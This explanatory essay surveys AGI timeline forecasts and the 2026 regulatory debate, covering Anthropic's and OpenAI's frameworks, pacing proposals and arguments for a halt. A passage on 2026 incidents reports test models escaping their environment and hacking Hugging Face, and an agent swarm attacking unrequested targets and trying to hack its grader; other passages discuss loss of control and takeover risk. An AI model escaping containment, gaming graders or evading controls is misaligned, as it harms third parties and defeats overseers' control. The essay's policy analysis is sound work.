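# Policy design under uncertainty about when AGI will arrive

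## AGI forecasts and the problem they pose for lawmakers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are trying to build it. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. Some expect it next year, others expect it around the middle of the century, and a few think the question is badly posed. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. A timeline is properly a probability distribution over years, though newspapers tend to report a single date.

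These forecasts matter to governments because a law often takes years to write. Rules that suit a technology arriving in 2028 may not suit one arriving in 2060, and legislators have to choose the rules before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. They must decide how much to rely on the forecasts, and what they can usefully do if they trust none of them very much.

### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose; the researchers directed, checked and corrected it.) Some definitions compare AI with a typical worker. A stricter one, "top-human-expert-dominating AI" or TED-AI, compares it with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative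 AI" is defined by its effects rather than its ability, as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored models on ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57 percent.

The choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey for the group AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was an even chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median forecast was an even chance by 2116.

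Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap in two ways. In one place they call it a real difference, because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere they attribute it to framing, meaning that people answer differently when the wording changes. The second explanation has some force. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do all or nearly all jobs too, and it is hard to see why that would take another seven decades. If framing does explain the gap, the survey is weaker evidence about AI than about how loosely even specialists hold their dates.

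RAND researchers ran exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

Some researchers conclude that there is no threshold to forecast, because AI abilities are uneven. Current systems are expert at programming but poor at some simple physical reasoning, and a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields might be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defends the concept of AGI by comparing it to a cloud high on a mountain. Hikers who see the cloud can sensibly pack ropes for the poor visibility, even though no single step will take them into it. The term "AGI" becomes less useful as AI gets closer to it, and Ord thinks AI has already reached the unclear boundary. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature*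 argued that the best existing models count as AGI, though Ord would set the bar a little higher.

The term "AGI" may be precise enough for planning, but it is much less useful as a legal trigger, meaning an observable condition, written down in advance, that brings a rule into force. A statute that took effect "when AGI arrives" would invite years of litigation over whether it had arrived. Lawmakers may not need the term for this purpose anyway. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion could appear before AGI under any definition.

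### Three stages, and the policies that belong to them

People who seem to disagree about AGI are sometimes forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- Capability exists once some system can do the work, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment comes when firms build that capability into products and workflows in wide use.
- Social transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or the balance between states.

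A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because a new technology can take years to affect the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay could be shorter with AGI. Companies can distribute software almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a sufficiently capable system might help companies adopt it.

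Capability is the stage that matters for security and safety. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, so Sarma and colleagues want security policy to follow demonstrated abilities. Officials would need access to models before release and the skill to test them. The most urgent policies therefore depend on the stage that the public is least able to see.

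Sarma and colleagues attach no separate policy to deployment. But it is the natural point for rules on use, such as product safety, liability and medical device approval, because by then a hospital or bank is using a particular system for a particular purpose. Policies for workers can wait for the third stage and respond to actual changes in wages and jobs. Work on the programs behind those policies has to start earlier, because better unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses and benefits that move with the worker all take years of legislation and administration. Sarma and colleagues think support for research and for training experts should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting is expensive.

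This assumes that the stages are spread out over time. If AI automated a broad range of office work within a year or two, evidence of job losses would arrive too late for a measured response.

### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Most published forecasts concern capability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid progress, collected laboratory leaders' predictions as of April 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, renewed his at Davos in January 2026, speaking of AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Researchers at Google DeepMind have been more guarded. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) called it "plausible" that developers would have powerful AI by 2030 and stressed their uncertainty.

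The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the newest forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The website Metaculus pools its users' predictions, while the Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of experts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, gives the panel's unusually exact definition.

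| Forecaster | Date | What would arrive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, from Kokotajlo and colleagues and Forethought | Within five years of April 2025; Amodei: most likely 2026–27 | AGI, with no common definition; Amodei: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Amodei's date assumes millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars |
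| AI Futures Project, November 2026, from Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | An automated AI researcher: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 | TED-AI, able to automate all white-collar work | The same |
| Metaculus, early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | About 2033 (median) | A system that meets the site's own criteria | A lower bar than many definitions of AGI |
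| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026, from Lee | 2050 (median) | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Answers predate the evidence of autumn 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023, from Sarma and colleagues | 2047 (median) | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Answers are three years old |

Averaging the rows would be a mistake because the forecasts cover different events and use different evidence. An automated AI researcher would take over one occupation, and the laboratory that had one might not tell anybody. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered AI taking over most non-physical work, with a limit on cost. Only the AI Futures Project's forecast uses evidence from autumn 2026.

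Single dates also hide how unsure the forecasters are. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80 percent interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median, for transformative AI, is 2038, with an interval from 3 years to 100. He suggests that a shrewd policymaker who heard all this would conclude that the forecasters have no idea when it will happen, and he thinks that is a fairer summary than any single year.

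The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025 its members considered 2027 the single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. By the end of that year Kokotajlo had shifted to about 2030. In April 2026 he moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would value above its entire staff of programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November Lifland moved his median for the automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027. These milestones differ, so the dates are not all directly comparable. Still, anyone who began drafting a bill in January 2026 based on the group's best guess would have seen that guess change before the end of the year.

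### Why more forecasting will not settle the matter soon

The November revision came mainly from a study published on 5 November by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, gaining about 29 points a year instead of 15 on a composite of many tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In what it called a guess, METR attributed about 80 percent of the extra speed to AI itself. It also judged that growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, could not explain the change, but it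 removed the specific evidence from the public version.

So the measurement is serious evidence that something has sped up at one company. The forecast depends on how much of that speedup AI caused, which is still a guess that outsiders can't check.

Well-informed readers of METR's study disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 percent. Naam was much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which draws on figures for how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models there complete far shorter tasks than the forecasts assume, and that at an 80 percent success rate, the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Some of this dispute may be about different companies, because METR studied Anthropic, while Naam used little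 data from Anthropic, which has released less of it. Better disclosure would help with that part, but Sarma and colleagues report that even people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasters have no track record on AGI that anyone can check, because no AGI forecast has yet come due. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 older predictions and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. Some newer predictions are too vague to score. The *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, gives no definition for judging whether it came true.

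Shorter-range AI forecasts can be checked against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the people with the best results on geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it, but only slightly. These results are a reason not to dismiss the laboratories' AGI dates as salesmanship, but they do not show that the dates are right. Skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to an event without precedent, just as the superforecasters' skill at geopolitics carried over poorly to AI.

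AI progress is also hard to measure. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, stop being informative once every leading model scores near the top. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86 percent, close to the level of human experts. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorising, came out in March 2025, and by February 2026 a Google model was scoring roughly 85 percent. High scores may also reflect test questions that leaked into the training data. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used those measurements in their own forecasts but concede that the method has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what length of task, if any, would correspond to a fully automated programmer.

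Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives, because short timelines attract money and talent, which may speed up development. The firms that predict the earliest dates are often the ones spending the most. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI's vagueness sustains investment, because no one can test a promise about an indefinite future, and that AGI's promoters use the same promise to make regulation look obsolete. This is a persuasive account of incentives, but a forecast can be convenient for the person who makes it and still be correct, and some of the shortest timelines now come from people who want development to slow down.

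Despite these doubts, the forecasts remain useful, mostly for showing that expected dates have moved earlier. The median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the AI Impacts median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Sarma and colleagues treat this shift as a real signal but give little weight to any particular year. That seems right, though, as they also note, forecasters read one another and may err together.

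### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers have met a version of this problem before. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in it, other systems depend on it and many people have organised their work around it, so controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later at low cost.

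With AGI, the late stage could be dangerous as well as expensive. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers must prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them, because waiting to observe the harm would be too dangerous. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events themselves arrive, when only the crudest responses will remain. Both arguments are strongest if progress is fast. If AI instead spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did, legislators would have decades of visible effects to learn from and would face something like Collingridge's ordinary problem.

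A government can therefore regulate too early, burdening useful work with rules aimed at the wrong danger, or too late, facing a dangerous capability without safeguards. Uncertainty about the date does not justify picking whichever date is most convenient. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Even if two ministers accepted the same probabilities, they could still disagree about policy because they weigh the harms and benefits differently.

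Three positions have formed around this choice. Some people want governments to impose enforceable duties on the leading developers now, before the evidence is complete, because they think AGI may be near and its harms may be hard to reverse. In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* reported one of the latest proposals for legislation, a five-part outline from Amodei. Those who regard AI as an ordinary technology, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect its effects to spread slowly and would regulate particular uses and demonstrated harms. A third group would build up the information, staff and legal powers for a quick response now, but hold back the most burdensome rules until signs of danger appear.

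## The case for binding rules now, because AGI may be near

People who want governments to bind the leading AI developers now rarely claim to know when AGI will arrive. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may be only a few years away.
2. Some of the harms it could cause would be irreversible.
3. Governments need years to pass a law and build an agency able to enforce it.
4. A government that waits for certainty will therefore act too late, so it should impose binding rules before it is certain.

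In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues for binding rules now because AGI may be near. He cites more than a decade of evidence that AI becomes predictably more capable as developers use more computing power. If that continues for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, so a bill introduced while AI looks like a toy might pass after AI has reached that level.

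The case depends mainly on the claim about irreversible harm. This is the evidence dilemma that Shah and colleagues described. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but they might have no second chance after an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system that nobody could switch off. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, concludes that assessments of this kind of risk have to be forward-looking.

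If that is right, as with Ord's volcano, the chance of AGI arriving soon doesn't have to be high to justify some binding rules, provided their burden is small compared with the harm. But the argument doesn't determine what the rules should contain, and its supporters differ widely on that.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei used to think binding safety rules were premature. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but the company didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. Amodei feared that a law written then would create pointless paperwork and miss the risks that mattered.

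Anthropic had already run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that mattered very little could take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list at all. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks. Anthropic instead backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that developers' disclosures would later help legislators write more precise rules.

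By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he argued, could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after.

He had earlier wanted to wait until the risks were definite, and by that standard the case was only partly made. In June the cyber risk was definite, but the others were still forecasts. A model's skill at hacking also reveals little about when AI will be able to do most other work. But Mythos does show that a dangerous ability can arrive before AGI, so a testing law could be worth having even if AGI took another thirty years.

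### How the aviation-style scheme would work

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a legislative framework published with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these thresholds at least once a year.

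These developers would have to assess their models for four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

The developers would run tests themselves, publish summaries of the results and issue a broader risk report at least every six months. They would report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted reports, and would publish its own opinion of the risks. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.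 A government agency might eventually do the evaluating itself.

On who may block a release, the essay is firmer than the framework. Amodei says the government should have the power to block a model that an outside assessment shows to be unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic offers a range of options and says legislators could start with a lighter one. In the version it spells out, an agency could act in any of these cases:

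- The developer had not published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time or access to do the job.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

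Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft implies. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but the framework doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. OpenAI's rival blueprint, which came out eight days earlier, is weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that the evaluator in OpenAI's scheme cannot block a release.

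The Trump administration was meanwhile blocking models by other means. On 12 June it used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this meant in practice that Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* called the result a de facto licensing scheme. So the government can act quickly when it is alarmed enough, which weakens the claim that only laws passed in advance will arrive in time. But Congress didn't design export controls to judge whether a model is safe, and the controls give developers no safety standard to meet.

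### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Similar but less severe incidents occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers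 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control the systems they already have. They are much weaker evidence about how close AGI is, since agents can be very good at hacking and still bad at most jobs. The figure of six to twelve months is Amodei's own estimate.

Supporters of short timelines have better evidence from the automation of AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but they find its effect on the speed of AI development less clear. METR's November study measured a speedup at Anthropic, but METR could only guess how much of it AI had caused.

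The July attack also exposed a gap in Anthropic's framework, which was about a month old. The framework is aimed mainly at deployed models, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The framework also counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The attack might have qualified under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but a company's lawyers could have disputed that.

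Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had partly halted work to deal with the problem, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also delayed the internal use of a new model and planned to move another 100 employees to safety work, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. But both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, and Anthropic released two in November, as the Bulgarian site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted. Anthropic put further general releases on hold only on 30 November, until it gets better at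 flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The pauses show that companies can slow down when they choose to, and that their leaders worry enough to give up some time. Poor security is reason enough to delay a model, so the pauses don't show that AGI is near. And a company that chooses a six-week delay might still resist a regulator that imposes a six-month one.

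### Proposals to slow development

Testing rules let companies build as fast as they like, as long as their models pass. Since July 2026, a growing number of people in the industry have argued that governments should also be able to control how fast AI is developed, which they call pacing.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the first of these proposals, a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Fortune, 2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask for a slowdown now. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

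The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. thezvi relays a rough count that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of what worries senior people at these companies than of what most employees think.

In August the AI Futures Project published four much more specific options. Its researchers had worked them out in "the better part of a week" and called them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause until something better is ready.

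Another option is to regulate how companies use their compute. At least 70 percent would go to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

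The researchers also suggest letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have a larger effect the faster AI was improving. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would therefore expect the rule to be a small burden, and could accept it.

In principle, they prefer a ceiling on risk, though they consider it the hardest option to carry out. For illustration, they suppose that going from the Automated Coder, which takes over all programming, to TED-AI, which beats the best experts, would take eighteen months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that regulation could cut this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that allows each a risk of about 1 percent a month. The FAA, by comparison,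 allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The researchers admit that their ceiling is "enormously high" and argue that even reaching it might be extremely difficult. All these numbers are guesses, and a law that used them would permit a risk that few voters would accept if they understood it.

In his September essay, Amodei calls for companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. As recently as June, he had warned against getting ahead of present dangers. By September, he thought AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer.

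He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He writes that the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

Amodei published his most specific outline for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and broader controls on pace. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Companies would also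 have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, which would close much of the gap that the July attack exposed.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Threshold | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | None | Government work on tools for a later slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, August: pause | All improvement of frontier models | All compute goes to outside customers | Federal order |
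| The same: compute shares | Compute for improving models | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the companies |
| The same: older models only | AI's role in AI research | Models must have finished training about nine months earlier | Auditors who can see how staff use AI |
| The same: risk ceiling | Existential risk from each company's work | About 1% a month on average | Several outside assessors, whose estimates the government would combine |
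| Amodei, September | The rate of unchecked progress | None given | Embedded evaluators, then agreements among companies and governments |
| Amodei, November | New models' role in building their successors | A wait of 60–90 days | Federal law |

Anthropic's self-imposed waiting period lasts only 14 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The company would presumably accept a longer delay if its competitors had to observe it too, which is the usual reason for wanting a law.

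When strict pacing should begin depends heavily on timelines. The AI Futures Project is confident that it should be in place by about the time the Automated Coder arrives. Its members' median forecasts for that arrival ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether strict pacing would already be worthwhile. They concede that waiting for the milestone is dangerous, because AI may have passed more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that this one has been reached. They all support immediate trials, especially of a rule reserving 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety research.

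None of this is law, and federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects its chances to improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, despite likely opposition from the White House.

### The demand for an international halt

Some campaigners think pacing is far too weak and want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, that called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

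The case for a halt starts from the fact that nobody knows how to verify that an AI more capable than its makers will remain safe. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. A slowdown would give researchers more time to solve this problem, but no one can say whether two or even twenty years would be enough, and if they weren't, the slowdown would only delay the disaster.

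Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the letter whom thezvi quotes, compares AI to a bridge. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent. If engineers gave such estimates of the chance that a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once. On this view, developers should have to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it, and the halt until then should be international. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so even rival governments would have a selfish reason to join.

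Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one side, while a halt would include those states. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Both criticisms seem fair.

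A halt has serious problems too. Governments would have to detect secret computing centres and maintain the agreement for as long as the research took. The AI Futures Project warns that chips could pile up unused during an international slowdown and cause a very sudden jump in AI abilities if the agreement collapsed. People would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn to control superintelligence by working on weaker models. If they can, careful progress is probably better than a halt, because they learn something from each new model. If the lessons don't carry over to AI that is smarter than its makers, careful progress mostly postpones the danger.

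### Do the proposers stand to gain?

Critics often accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies write the regulations and shut out newcomers. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies". Anthropic also has investors to please. It listed its shares in November, and Parekh notes that they rose about 8 percent in early trading when Amodei published his legislative outline.

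Anthropic's framework partly answers this charge. Its thresholds exempt almost every start-up. Anthropic also wants states to be able to pass their own laws unless Congress enacts something at least as strict, and it says that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. It would be odd for a company to request these terms if it wanted regulation to shield it. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei's November essay did not discuss restraining regulators, but the June framework suggests court approval, equal treatment of companies and fast appeals.

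The charge is stronger for companies just above the thresholds. A challenger that spent $1 billion a year on research but had little revenue would face the same duties as Anthropic, with far less money to meet them. Pacing could also protect the current leaders by holding everyone in place. If the companies arranged it among themselves, it would look much like a cartel, and Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. But Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a similar law would restrain the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up.

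### Would early rules miss the real risks?

Amodei raised this objection before 2026, and he now tries to meet it with a short list of risks, regular reviews and evaluators who use judgement instead of a fixed checklist. These features help, but the July attack, which came within weeks of the framework's publication, still fell partly outside it. Amodei could extend his proposals to cover internal models in his next essay, but if the framework had been law, Congress would have had to amend it.

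Flexible rules are easier to update but also easier to game. thezvi says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its real policy, and he doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. The AI Futures Project sees a similar trade-off in its own proposals. Auditors can check compute shares fairly objectively, but the shares are a poor measure of danger. Risk assessments measure danger more directly, but companies would press assessors for favourable results, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

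The objection therefore weakens the case for some rules more than others. A duty to admit evaluators, report incidents or protect models from theft is useful whichever danger appears first. A fixed compute share or waiting period addresses one danger, the rapid automation of AI research, and could hold back useful work without any benefit if that danger is still decades away. Legislators who doubt the short timelines can still support evaluators and incident reports, but they have much less reason to require compute shares or waiting periods by law.

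## The case for regulating AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that legislators worry too much about when AGI will arrive. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that a more capable model changes the economy only after people build products with it and reorganise their work around those products, and both steps take a long time. If that is right, governments will have decades to deal with most of AI's effects as they appear, even if a laboratory announces AGI next year.

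### Why the effects could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes. Invention produces better AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides diffusion into early adoption, when people learn to use the products, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit them. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where AI has spread unusually fast.

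AI products lag behind AI methods because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't put unsafe cars on the roads to learn faster. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to adapt AI to one workplace at a time.

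Safety concerns then slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further, often for good reason.

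Organisations are also slow to adapt to new technology. American factories took decades to profit from electricity because owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

A sudden improvement in AI methods would therefore not change the economy as suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when machines make a task cheap, people move to work that machines can't yet do. This keeps changing which tasks are economically valuable, so AGI, if defined by those tasks, keeps moving further away.

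The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and banks, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators already oversee the work. It is weaker for office work that few laws cover. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because a sufficiently capable AI might help its owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" constrain its progress.

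Narayanan replies that companies hoping for "drop-in" AI workers are repeating the factory owners' mistake. The comparison seems right for today's AI agents, which need a lot of supervision. It would be less convincing for an AI that could do everything a new employee can, because companies already know how to take on new employees.

### Their replies to faster progress

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities improve quickly. They wrote that a new breakthrough therefore shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't have convinced anyone of it either, though it apparently convinced some people.

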